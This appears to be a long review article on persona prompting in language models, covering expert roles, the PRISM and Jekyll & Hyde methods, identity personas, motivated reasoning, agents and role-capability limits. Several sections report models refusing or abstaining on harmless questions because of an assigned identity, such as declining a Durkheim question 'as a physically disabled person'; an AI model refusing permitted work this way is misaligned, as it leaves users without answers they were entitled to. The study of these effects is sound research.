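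One question Mistral failed with a persona asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it counted only one of the 36 outcomes as having a lower total and answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes, which led to a wrong answer.

A "safety monitor" persona had a clearer benefit. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79. However, the persona's text also includes an instruction to maintain "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which might have worked without the job title.

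Hu and colleagues suggest that persona text puts a model into an instruction-following mode in which it recalls facts less well. They call this "a possible explanation", and their experiments compare scores but do not test the mechanism directly.

Their proposed remedy, PRISM, is meant to keep the benefits of personas and avoid the losses. The model generates questions suited to each of twelve personas and answers every question with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped, and selects the persona's answer only if it rates that answer better both times. The selected answers are used to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that reproduces the persona's style without the persona text. A separate component, called a gate, uses an early internal representation of each new request to either switch the adapter on or leave the original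 model to answer as usual.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. Refusals on JailbreakBench rose from 55.7% with the model's default prompt to 62.0%, about half the gain from the persona prompt. The gate was right only 68.8% of the time. Hu and colleagues used PRISM only with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they say its benefits at larger sizes are untested.

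An earlier design for PRISM had the model score each answer separately instead of comparing answers in pairs. Mistral preferred the answers it wrote as a mathematician in 68 of 100 cases, even though that persona lowered its MT-Bench maths score by almost three points. Hu and colleagues found that the model gave higher scores to longer, more elaborate answers. Developers who ask a model to judge whether a persona helps could easily be misled in the same way.

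### Large gains that may come from formatting

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step, tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, and reported gains of up to 44 points. The paper appeared in October 2026, so the positive results aren't all from the early days of ChatGPT.

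The 44-point gain comes from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on the AQuA algebra problems. It scored 20.9% with the plain question, 23.2% when asked to think step by step, and 67.3% when given a role. The first two scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among AQuA's five options, but the model is unlikely to have been guessing, since it solved 86% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems without a role. More likely, the scoring software failed to extract its answers. Khan and colleagues' software searched each reply for text in the expected form, such as a capital letter from A to E, so a change in layout could change the score without any change in the reasoning.

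Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step seemed to lower its AQuA score from 80.3% to 67.7%. Giving Microsoft's Phi-4 a role lowered its score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 73.2% to 40.0%. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, the predefined roles changed the scores of all five OpenAI models by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Khan and colleagues also chose some of the roles in a way that favours those roles. They tested eight on GPT-4o-mini, then gave the larger OpenAI models the one that had scored highest on the same benchmark. When GPT-4.1 instead chose its own role from a description of the AQuA task, it scored 68.5%, far below its score with no role and about the same as its score with the step-by-step instruction alone.

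*Scientific Agents* (2026), also from October, has better controls. It tests detailed profiles of scientific professions on nine text benchmarks and compares each profile with several alternatives. On average, the matching profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +0.2). It also scored 0.5 points below a one-sentence persona, 0.9 below a general guide to careful work and 0.3 below a profile from an unrelated field. These gaps are small, but if professional identity mattered much, the matching profile should have beaten the unrelated one.

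The interval makes a useful average gain on these benchmarks unlikely. The score on SuperGPQA, the best known of them, rose from 71.4% to 72.2%, which could be chance. The score on medical questions from MedXpertQA fell by 2.2 points, but whether that loss is significant depends on how the questions are grouped. ChemBench couldn't have shown much of a gain because scores were above 90% under every prompt.

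### Answer flips in both directions

Averages like these can hide answer flips, which Kim and colleagues counted on four of their tasks.

| Task | Wrong without persona, right with it | Right without persona, wrong with it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 15.75% | 13.78% | +1.97 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 12.31% | 10.31% | +2.00 |
| Object Tracking | 18.13% | 12.93% | +5.20 |
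| Coin Flip | 4.00% | 18.00% | −14.00 |

On AQuA, 75 of the 254 answers flipped, for a net gain of five correct answers. One question gives the height and shadow length of an ant and asks how long a taller ant's shadow is. The model got it wrong without a persona and right as a mathematician. On a puzzle about three friends swapping presents, it tracked the presents correctly without a persona but made a mistake tracking them as a "Gift Exchange Analyst".

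Some of these flips would probably have occurred if the same prompt had been run twice, so the persona didn't necessarily cause all of them. The Coin Flip row also needs some caution because it implies that accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.4%, but in the paper's three-run averages a persona improved GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on this task and left Llama 3 almost unchanged. The Wharton tests provide firmer evidence because each question was repeated 25 times. Basil and colleagues also found that personas had large effects on individual questions, but these effects went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

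*Persona Non Grata* (2026) offers a way to put a number on such instability. It takes the questions that a persona gets right under different experimental settings and compares the overlap with the total. For two settings with correct sets $A$ and $B$, this is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A value of 0 means that the same questions were answered correctly both times, and 1 means there was no overlap. Accuracy on AQuA changed by only two points between the runs with and without a persona, but the value was 0.44, because 95 questions were answered correctly both times and 170 at least once.

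Kim and colleagues base a method called Jekyll & Hyde on the flips. If the two prompts fail on different questions, a system that could tell which answer was right would beat either prompt alone. Their system asks the model which job would suit the question. The model then answers once in that role and once without it, and an evaluator, which is the same model with different instructions, picks the better answer. Because models often pick whichever answer comes first, the evaluator judges the pair in both orders. It tries up to five times to reach the same verdict in both, and if it can't, the system returns "Can't answer".

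In the published version, Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) report an average gain for GPT-4 of 9.98 percentage points over no persona across the twelve tasks. More than half of this gain comes from Last Letter, where a persona alone did nearly as well as the full system. Without that task, the average gain is about 4 points. The full system adds only about 1.5 points over using a persona on every question.

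Jekyll & Hyde also takes more computation, with about four to five runs of the model per question in the tests on AQuA and Object Tracking. A simpler way to use those runs is to ask the same question several times without a persona and take the most common answer. Jekyll & Hyde beat this kind of voting on both tasks with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Llama 3 8B it scored lower than voting on both, with 54.1% against 60.6% on AQuA and 48.6% against 49.9% on Object Tracking, probably because a small model doesn't judge its own answers well enough. Even a perfect evaluator can't pick a correct answer when both prompts produce wrong ones, which happened on a third of the AQuA questions.

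Some evidence suggests that generating a role for each question gives steadier results than writing one by hand. With three handwritten roles on AQuA (maths teacher, mathematician and maths tutor), Llama 3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 2.1 for generated roles, though average accuracy was about the same. These figures rest on only three runs each, but the variation is striking for such similar job titles. A follow-up paper, *Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026), combines the two prompts within a single answer, continuing at each step with whichever version the model is more confident about.

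### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Most of these benchmarks supply the question, all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. A tax adviser also has to notice missing information, decide which risks to mention and explain the result to someone who may not know the terms. A persona could affect how well a model does any of these tasks without changing its multiple-choice scores.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tests expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 roles in six fields. The average differences were again small, but the character of the answers changed considerably. Expert roles did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology, while the baseline was often better for explaining a concept concisely. The questions were artificial and built around the roles, and a language model judged the answers. Hu and colleagues found that their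 own model judge favored long answers, so the advantage in advisory fields could partly reflect answers that sound more professional.

The tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Kong and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newest models in the Wharton report date from the first half of 2025. Khan and colleagues published in October 2026 but used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open-weight models, and they left out models trained to reason at length before answering. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that people expected personas to help a lot when language models first came out, "but it matters less today".

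The gains could plausibly fade with newer models, which usually write out their steps without being given a role. The losses may not fade in the same way. Among the small models that Hu and colleagues tested, those with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy under a persona, though Llama's odd scores account for much of that pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals also suggest that a model can follow a role too closely, and better training in following instructions could make this more common.

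## Experiments that give the model a social identity

Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals to answer questions outside its assigned expertise at least fitted the role, but the persona doesn't justify a refusal when a model declines a physics question because its prompt describes it as a religious person. In models from 2023, social-identity personas like this one often lowered accuracy far more than expert roles did. There is less evidence on later models, and most of it comes from other kinds of task.

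Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) reported the first large experiment of this kind in *Bias Runs Deep*. They mention several reasons for assigning such an identity, including creating game characters, rehearsing difficult conversations and simulating subjects for social science.

### Nineteen identities on 24 sets of questions

The 19 personas covered disability, religion, race, gender and politics. Gupta and colleagues tested them on about 4,200 questions, made up of 22 subjects from MMLU, a set about sports and 257 short programming problems. An answer to a programming problem counted as correct if the Python code passed the tests supplied with the problem.

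Most of the work used GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the June 2023 version that Kong and colleagues also tested. The persona went in the system prompt in three different wordings, and the model answered every question three times under each, so every score is an average of nine runs. For the baseline, the word "Human" took the persona's place in the same three wordings. Losses are given as a share of the accuracy under the comparison persona:

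$$\frac{A_{\text{comparison}} - A_{\text{persona}}}{A_{\text{comparison}}}$$

A fall from 60% to 40% is a drop of 20 percentage points, but a relative drop of 33%. The table shows the number of sets, out of 24, in which each persona scored significantly below "Human".

| Persona | Sets with a significant drop |
|---|---|
| Physically disabled person | 23 |
| Religious person | 21 |
| Atheist | 20 |
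| Christian | 17 |
| Trump supporter | 12 |
| Jewish person, lifelong Republican | 8 each |
| Lifelong Democrat | 5 |
| African person | 4 |
| Non-binary person | 3 |
| Able-bodied person, Obama supporter, Hispanic person | 2 each |
| Asian person, transgender woman, transgender man | 1 each |
| Man, woman, Caucasian person | 0 |

The physically disabled persona did worst, scoring on average 33% lower than the able-bodied persona in relative terms. Compared with the "Human" persona, its largest drop in score was 64%, in high school world history, and the religious persona's score dropped 69% in college chemistry.

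Gupta and colleagues say that 80% of the personas showed bias, defined as a significant drop on at least one set. This is a weak criterion, since 24 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level can easily produce one or two false positives. Chance could explain the single drops for the Asian and transgender personas, but not drops on 20 or more sets.

Many of the gaps fit familiar stereotypes. The religious persona scored 56% below the atheist in college physics, and the Trump supporter scored 27% below the Obama supporter on questions about moral scenarios. On the programming problems, the Trump supporter's success rate was 49% below the Obama supporter's, and the religious persona's was 44% below the atheist's.

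Stereotypes about ability don't explain all of the lower scores. The atheist persona did worse than "Human" on 20 sets, and there is no common stereotype of atheists as bad at science. Some of the drop may come from answers that bring up the persona's identity whether or not it is relevant. With the atheist persona, the model declined one question, writing that it didn't believe in an absolute poverty line "drawn by any higher power".

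### Refusals and less visible errors

Abstentions made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious persona and 35% for the atheist. The model usually cited the identity as its reason for abstaining. In one case it wrote that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't read anything related to the work of the sociologist Durkheim. When Gupta and colleagues asked the same model directly whether disabled people are worse at maths, it rejected the idea, so a developer who checked for prejudice by asking such questions would have found none.

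For the personas based on race, gender and politics, abstentions made up less than 11% of errors. To find out whether the model also reasoned worse, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions the model attempted under both. Large gaps remained. On college mathematics, for example, the Trump supporter persona scored 39% below the Obama supporter persona. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the comparison used one wording and one run, and the college mathematics set has only 99 questions. But if the effect is real, it is more worrying for a product than abstentions are, since users can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

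Oh and colleagues describe personas as a choice between working styles. This would explain such errors if some identities make the model less likely to work carefully, but nobody has tested that explanation on these personas.

When a persona combined an identity that greatly lowered the model's score with one that lowered it little or not at all, as in "a physically disabled man", the score fell between those for the two identities alone. But the model scored higher as a physically disabled religious person than as either a physically disabled person or a religious person. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when only one of the identities triggers a biased answer to a question, the other counteracts it. The higher score is hard to reconcile with the idea that each label subtracts a fixed amount of ability.

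### Whether the prompts asked for it

An obvious objection is that the model was instructed to behave this way, since all three prompt wordings invite it to perform at the persona's level. One says that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Another demands answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third says it is critical to stay true to the role's characteristics.

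The "Human" baseline is evidence against part of the objection. It used the same wordings, and its accuracy didn't differ significantly from accuracy with no persona, so telling the model to mirror a persona's abilities doesn't lower scores by itself. The prompts also contain no statement that disabled people are bad at history. A faithful imitation of a physically disabled person would answer history questions about as well as anyone else, so the assumption that such a person couldn't must have come from the model.

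The wording could still have made the problem worse. Gupta and colleagues tested ten candidate wordings by assigning the model the identity of an 18-year-old physically disabled Jewish blonde African-American queer person, then asking about its age, hair colour, religion and other traits. They dropped any wording under which it got an answer wrong. This favours prompts that push the model strongly to adopt the identity. One of the three wordings they kept produced noticeably larger losses than the average.

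The plain sentence "You are a religious person" might therefore do little harm unless the prompt also tells the model to match that person's abilities. The "Human" baseline can't rule this out, because there is nothing about being human for the added instruction to exaggerate. The plain sentence was among the ten candidates, but the published accuracy results cover only the three longer wordings. Those results probably apply better to products that instruct a model to stay in character than to those that mention an identity in passing.

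### Instructions against stereotyping

Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding to the prompt. They tested 11 general instructions, including two against stereotyping, and separately tried giving the persona a relevant job, as in "a physically disabled historian". They used four sets of questions for each pair of personas, and the table shows the average relative gap across those sets for some of the instructions.

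| Addition to the prompt | Disabled compared with able-bodied | Religious compared with atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't make stereotypical assumptions about this role | 35% | 40% |
| Refusing to answer is not acceptable | 26% | 46% |
| This role has abilities equal to any human's | 25% | 54% |
| This person is an expert in the subject | 50% | 20% |
| A job that fits the subject | 6% | 1% |

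The warning against stereotypes left most of the gap in place. The main text of *Bias Runs Deep* presents the "expert in the subject" instruction as the best of the general ones. That is true for the religious persona, but the instruction slightly widened the gap for the disabled persona. The instruction about equal abilities had the opposite pattern. A developer who tested either instruction on a single identity might well conclude that it worked.

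One of the "try your best" instructions widened the gap for the religious persona from 53% to 83%. It told the model to make every effort to answer "while staying within the scope of this role", and the reminder about the role presumably outweighed the encouragement.

Only the job titles worked for both pairs. In world history, the disabled persona's deficit shrank from 71% to 2.5%, so the model already had the knowledge. Expert roles seldom improve on a plain prompt, but here they reduced the harm caused by another part of the same prompt. However, the developer has to know the subject in advance to choose the right role. A general assistant may get a history question and then a chemistry question in the same conversation, and as Gupta and colleagues note, some requests have no obvious matching profession.

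### How far this applies to other models

Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models, using 12 personas with one wording and one run each. The table shows the largest number of sets, out of 24, on which any two personas from the same group differed significantly.

| Group | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
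| Disability | 23 | 23 | 3 | 2 |
| Religion | 19 | 23 | 10 | 6 |
| Politics | 9 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Race | 3 | 23 | 17 | 0 |
| Gender | 3 | 23 | 13 | 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four, was the least affected. The paper reports bias in this model for 42% of personas, or five of the 12: the physically disabled person, the religious person, the atheist and the supporters of Trump and Obama. Their overall accuracy differed significantly from that of "Human", but the differences were small. Gaps on some individual sets were sizeable, and the religious persona scored up to 20% below the Jewish one.

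The affected identities also varied by model. Disability mattered most in the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and least in Llama 2. Race and gender had little effect in the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but affected nearly every set in the November version. The November tests used only one wording, which may explain part of this increase but probably not all of it. A developer can't take a list of risky identities from one model and apply it to another.

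Some of this behaviour has probably faded. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open-weight models refused harmless classification tasks under 15 personas. One task, natural language inference, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Llama 2 13B refused it 12.6% of the time, while every model in the later Llama 3 series refused it less than 0.1% of the time. Refusals to rate a text's offensiveness fell from 87% in Llama 2 13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2 3B.

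The trend wasn't universal. Google's first 7B Gemma model refused 0.2% of the offensiveness ratings, but the 9B model from the next generation refused 13%, nearly all of them because of the persona. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging from about 4% for an able-bodied persona to nearly 15% for a Black persona across models and tasks. The White persona had the second-highest rate, at 12%, which suggests that any mention of race triggers some models' safety training. In a statistical comparison, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

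Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how "a Muslim person", for example, would classify a text, which is a weaker form of role play than telling the model to be that person. Their software counted a reply as a refusal only if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so it would have missed an abstention that begins "As a religious person". It also didn't check whether the remaining answers were right. The study is decent evidence that refusals have declined in two model families, but it provides little evidence about hidden errors.

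*Persona Non Grata* tested 41 personas on five small open-weight models, under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen). The best and worst personas for a task could change with the combination, and question format contributed more to this instability than temperature. The ranking changed even for Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy differed by only about one point between two typical combinations. The GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 results above each come from one wording and one question format, so the order of their personas deserves little weight.

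Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026. Their figures show that an irrelevant identity can severely reduce a model's accuracy, but not that it does so in current products.

### Political identity and the reading of evidence

An identity can also affect which conclusions a model favours. In humans, psychologists call this motivated reasoning, when people judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for it in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, using eight personas that covered four political and demographic attributes. They used two tasks from studies of human subjects.

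The first task was to tell true headlines from misinformation. Personas made the models up to 9% worse at this than they were without one. The second task was to interpret numerical evidence, including evidence on gun control. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret this evidence correctly when the right answer matched their assigned politics.

Suppose, as an invented example, that crime fell in 200 of the 300 cities that banned handguns and in 80 of the 100 cities that didn't. At a glance, the ban looks better because 200 is more than 80, but crime fell in only 67% of the cities with a ban, compared with 80% of those without. A supporter of gun control might stop at the raw counts, while an opponent has a reason to work out the percentages. If the labels on the two groups were swapped, the supporter would have a reason to work out the percentages and the opponent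 might stop at the counts.

The 90% figure is a relative increase, so a rise from 40% correct to 76% would count as 90% more likely. It is also a maximum, and most combinations of model and persona will have had smaller effects. This kind of error is still more troubling than a general loss of accuracy, because gains on evidence that suits the persona can hide losses on other evidence when the scores are averaged.

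As in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, corrections in the prompt mostly failed. Dash and colleagues found conventional debiasing prompts largely ineffective.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' behaviour is "human-like" by giving ten models the materials from four experiments on political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016. The original researchers had tried to induce motivated reasoning in various ways, such as telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation. The models had no persona in the main tests, and none of their response patterns correlated strongly with the human pattern. Many models also failed to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough usable replies in all four experiments.

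Pate and colleagues then repeated one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, with personas that matched the original participants on ten characteristics, including race, income and party. The personas changed the models' answers, but the correlations with the human results stayed low and weren't significant. Without personas, the models had supported both technologies under almost every condition, so there was little variation to compare with the human results.

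These results don't refute Dash and colleagues, who tested whether an assigned identity tilts a model's reading of evidence. These results come from a test of whether cues that sway people also sway models. It is quite possible that a Republican persona makes a model write what it predicts a Republican would say, without anything resembling a wish to protect an identity. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on the answer. It matters more to researchers who want to replace survey respondents with personas, because a model can be biased in a different way from people.

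### Labels and explanations for hate speech

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested whether personas help models judge posts for moderation or explain their decisions. They had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech and list the words that justified each label. The models either had no persona or were told to think as one of 21 personas, such as "Muslim" or "right-wing".

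The effect on the labels depended on the model. Of the 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral Medium's labels, while 16 made Qwen3-32B's significantly worse. The labels from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, changed least. No persona significantly increased the overlap between the words any model chose as its explanation and those that human annotators had marked, and several reduced it.

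Mistral's gains may come mostly from flagging fewer posts rather than from better judgement. All three models were too quick to call a post offensive or hateful, and 301 of the 500 posts were normal, so any persona that makes a model more reluctant to flag posts will tend to score better on this set. The personas that labelled posts best did label fewer of them too harshly, and the right-wing persona clearly beat the left-wing one for Mistral and GPT-OSS. A company that chose a right-wing persona on this evidence would in effect be adjusting its threshold for hate speech, and could get the opposite result on a set with more hateful posts.

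In one example, a post said white South Africans look "corporate" in their swimming costumes. Human annotators had labeled it hate speech. GPT-OSS labeled it hate speech when playing someone with higher education, offensive when playing a left-wing person or someone with no formal education, and normal when playing a right-wing person. Its reasoning also included a caricature of the person with no formal education, with the line "I ain't never been to school much" before the verdict.

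In a study by Yang and colleagues, giving models a demographic persona did not significantly improve their agreement with the labels or explanations of people from the matching group. The study used annotations from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, on two less sensitive tasks, answering commonsense questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Qwen3 did worse with some personas, dropping 9.2% on film reviews when given the persona of a young Black woman. With or without a persona, the models' labels agreed most with those of the older Black and white annotators.

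These models are much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the results suggest a milder problem. Twelve personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity gave nearly identical labels on the two less sensitive tasks. On hate speech, where people disagree more, politics produced the most disagreement between personas in all three models.

### Agents that act in character

An agent that acts on a wrong judgement may do damage before anyone reads its answer. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 personas defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or profession. They tested the models on five agent benchmarks: a competitive card game, household tasks in a simulated home, operating system commands, database queries and online shopping.

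The table shows each model's score without a persona, followed by the range of scores under the six personas for race or origin.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 78.2 (59.1 to 70.9) | 71.2 (45.0 to 77.0) | 61.7 (37.9 to 57.9) |
| Household tasks | 52 (46 to 56) | 86 (86 to 92) | 72 (70 to 76) |
| Computer commands | 34.0 (31.9 to 38.2) | 31.9 (31.9 to 38.2) | 45.8 (43.1 to 49.3) |
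| Database queries | 50.7 (48.0 to 51.3) | 33.7 (32.7 to 33.7) | 55.7 (54.3 to 56.7) |
| Online shopping | 58.2 (57.2 to 58.9) | 57.0 (56.7 to 58.5) | 60.6 (60.2 to 63.6) |

The largest drop was 26.2 points, when DeepSeek-V3 played the card game as a person from Africa. Scores on the technical tasks and online shopping changed much less, and some rose. Cao and colleagues conclude that personas interfere most with strategy and planning, and that the pattern sometimes mirrors human stereotypes.

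The card game results fit stereotypes poorly. Of these six personas, "from Africa" performed worst for DeepSeek-V3, "White" for Qwen3 and "from America" for GPT-4o mini. A Christian persona cut DeepSeek-V3's score from 71.2 to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o mini's results on strategic tasks.

A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that the extra messages used to assign the personas disrupted the game. Cao and colleagues began each persona conversation with a message telling the model who it was, followed by a scripted reply in which the model offered to help with any questions. The baseline had neither message. In the table above, 17 of the 18 card game scores with a persona are below the baseline, which fits this explanation. Gupta and colleagues could check for this effect with their "Human" persona, but this experiment has no equivalent.

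Both conditions included the extra messages, so these can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.0 as a White person and 45.0 as a person from Africa. The 32-point gap looks too large to ignore, but Cao and colleagues report no significance tests. Without knowing how much the score varies between repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the identity.

The household results are weaker still. Every score in that row is an even number, which suggests that the benchmark had 50 tasks worth two points each. Cao and colleagues link GPT-4o mini's lower score with a male persona to stereotypes about men and housework. That score was 88% of the baseline, a drop of about three tasks out of 50, and the non-binary persona's gain was about the same size. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

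A better baseline would keep both opening messages but replace the identity with "a person". If the card game scores still fell by ten points or more, the prompt's format would be the problem, and developers who open agent conversations with a scripted exchange would have reason to worry regardless of the identity they assign.

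## Roles that imply limited ability, and models trained to reason

Unlike a person's race or religion, a role such as "You are a kindergartener" implies limited ability in algebra, so a faithful imitation should get algebra wrong. Models from 2023 often scored lower in roles like this. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, mostly don't. They tend to adopt a childish voice but still solve the problem, and some do so even when the prompt tells them to keep to the role's level of ability.

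### Simulated children in older models

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. The parent acted out a standard test from child psychology, in which Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there. From about age four, most children say the cupboard.

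Overall, the models answered correctly more often as the simulated child got older. But GPT-4 was often right about the chocolate even when playing a one-year-old. Milička and colleagues suspect that the training that makes GPT-4 a helpful assistant also makes it too accurate in such roles. One reply shows how hard it is to imitate a child's mistake. Playing a two-year-old, the model correctly answered "Cupboard!" but added that a child this young would choose the cupboard because they wouldn't understand what Maxi had missed. A child with that misunderstanding would choose the drawer.

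The test is famous, and the training text probably included descriptions of how children of each age do on it. School exams are a better check. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 questions from a national US assessment and told them to answer as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12. They converted each score to a percentile among real students, so a perfect imitation would score at the 50th percentile. These are some of the results for grade 4 mathematics.

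| Model | No role | Average fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 |

Both o3-mini, the reasoning model, and Llama 3.1 70B, which isn't one, hardly changed, so general strength may explain this as much as training in reasoning does. In the Wharton tests, however, all three low-knowledge roles lowered the accuracy of another reasoning model, o4-mini, on PhD-level science.

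### An exam with a ceiling for each role

Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, built RoleCapBench to test this directly. It has 1,568 multiple-choice questions, 392 at each of four levels: elementary (grades 3 to 5), intermediate (grades 6 to 8), high school, and A-level, the British exam taken at the end of school. The six roles are a kindergartener, students in primary school, middle school, high school and college, and a university teacher. Each role has a ceiling, and Sarapat and colleagues call correct answers above it "role-capability leakage".

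One of the high school questions asks which expression is a factor of

$$x^4 - x^3 - 11x^2 + 5x + 30$$

and offers $x+2$, $x-2$, $x+5$ and $x-5$. Setting $x=-2$ gives 16 + 8 − 44 − 10 + 30 = 0, so the answer is $x+2$. If a model picks this as a high school student, the answer counts towards its in-role accuracy, the share it gets right at or below the role's ceiling. If it picks the same option as a middle school student, the answer counts towards above-role accuracy. A model that treats the role as a limit should score high on the first measure and low on the second. For a kindergartener every question is above the ceiling, and for a college student or university teacher none is.

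Sarapat and colleagues tested eight prompt designs on three small open-weight reasoning models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo 3 7B Think). Each cell gives in-role accuracy, then above-role accuracy.

| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 91.2% / 84.4% | 93.1% / 89.8% | 88.1% / 81.1% |
| Role with its abilities and style | 91.0% / 83.0% | 92.6% / 87.3% | 88.1% / 80.8% |
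| Pattern for thinking in role | 89.6% / 66.7% | 88.1% / 73.3% | 87.7% / 78.6% |
| Rules against using knowledge beyond the role | 87.4% / 51.9% | 92.7% / 65.1% | 88.7% / 80.5% |
| Answer "idk" if beyond the role | 78.8% / 37.2% | 92.0% / 43.4% | 87.8% / 80.2% |
| "idk" and a syllabus | 89.6% / 55.5% | 92.4% / 69.6% | 88.1% / 81.5% |
| Pre-filled start | 87.0% / 49.8% | 87.3% / 52.7% | 51.1% / 24.9% |
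| Pre-filled start and a syllabus | 87.9% / 56.8% | 87.9% / 46.4% | 68.4% / 37.3% |

When the prompt gave only a role, overall accuracy was nearly the same for the kindergartener and the university teacher, and within a percentage point of the score with no role. The three models answered 73% to 86% of the A-level questions correctly when given the kindergartener role.

In its reasoning on the factor question, Qwen writes that a kindergartener couldn't understand the polynomial. It then writes that solving it would break character, "but failing to answer the user's intent is worse." Its reply works through the substitution in a cheerful voice and gives the correct option.

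That is a defensible reading of the prompt. "You are a kindergarten student" isn't an instruction to fail, and the user asks for one of four letters. Calling the result leakage assumes that a role limits ability, which isn't stated in this prompt. The high scores in the first row therefore show that these models don't treat a role alone as a limit. The stricter prompts test whether they can keep to one.

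### Telling the model where to stop

The instruction to answer "idk" worked best on Gemma and Qwen, cutting each model's accuracy on questions above the role's level by more than 45 points. On questions the role should be able to answer, Qwen's accuracy barely fell, but Gemma's fell by 12 points. Surprisingly, adding a syllabus of what the role would know reversed much of the effect. Results also varied widely between roles, which the averages don't show, so a developer who tested only the kindergartener could misjudge how well the prompt works for the middle school student.

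OLMo did not follow any of these instructions. Sarapat and colleagues noticed that its reasoning rarely mentions the assigned role, so they designed a method called Injection to make the reasoning address it. Injection combines strict rules with a pre-written opening that states the role and its limits, from which the model must continue its reasoning. OLMo's accuracy on questions above its role's ability fell to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions suited to the role also fell, to 51.1%.

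According to the paper's abstract, Injection reduces above-role accuracy by up to 56 points and in-role accuracy by less than 6 points for most models. Those two figures come from different models. OLMo had the 56-point reduction, but it also lost 37 points in-role. For Qwen, the "idk" instruction did better than Injection on both measures. Injection's main advantage is on the one model that the other methods did not affect, where it also reduced in-role accuracy the most.

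### Training on checked answers

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, software checks the final answers regardless of tone, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Oh and colleagues argue that this training therefore favors careful working, which tends to earn the reward, over childish guessing, which mostly doesn't.

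In their idealised version, where the training problems come with personas attached, the training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor under every persona. If accuracy under persona $p$ starts at $\mu_p$, it ends at

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p}{e^{1/\beta}\mu_p + 1 - \mu_p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for straying from the original model. Take the invented professor and child from earlier, who started at 87.5% and 55%. If training multiplies the odds by nine, they end at about 98% and 92%. The ratio of the worst to the best rises from 0.63 to 0.93, because the child had more room to improve.

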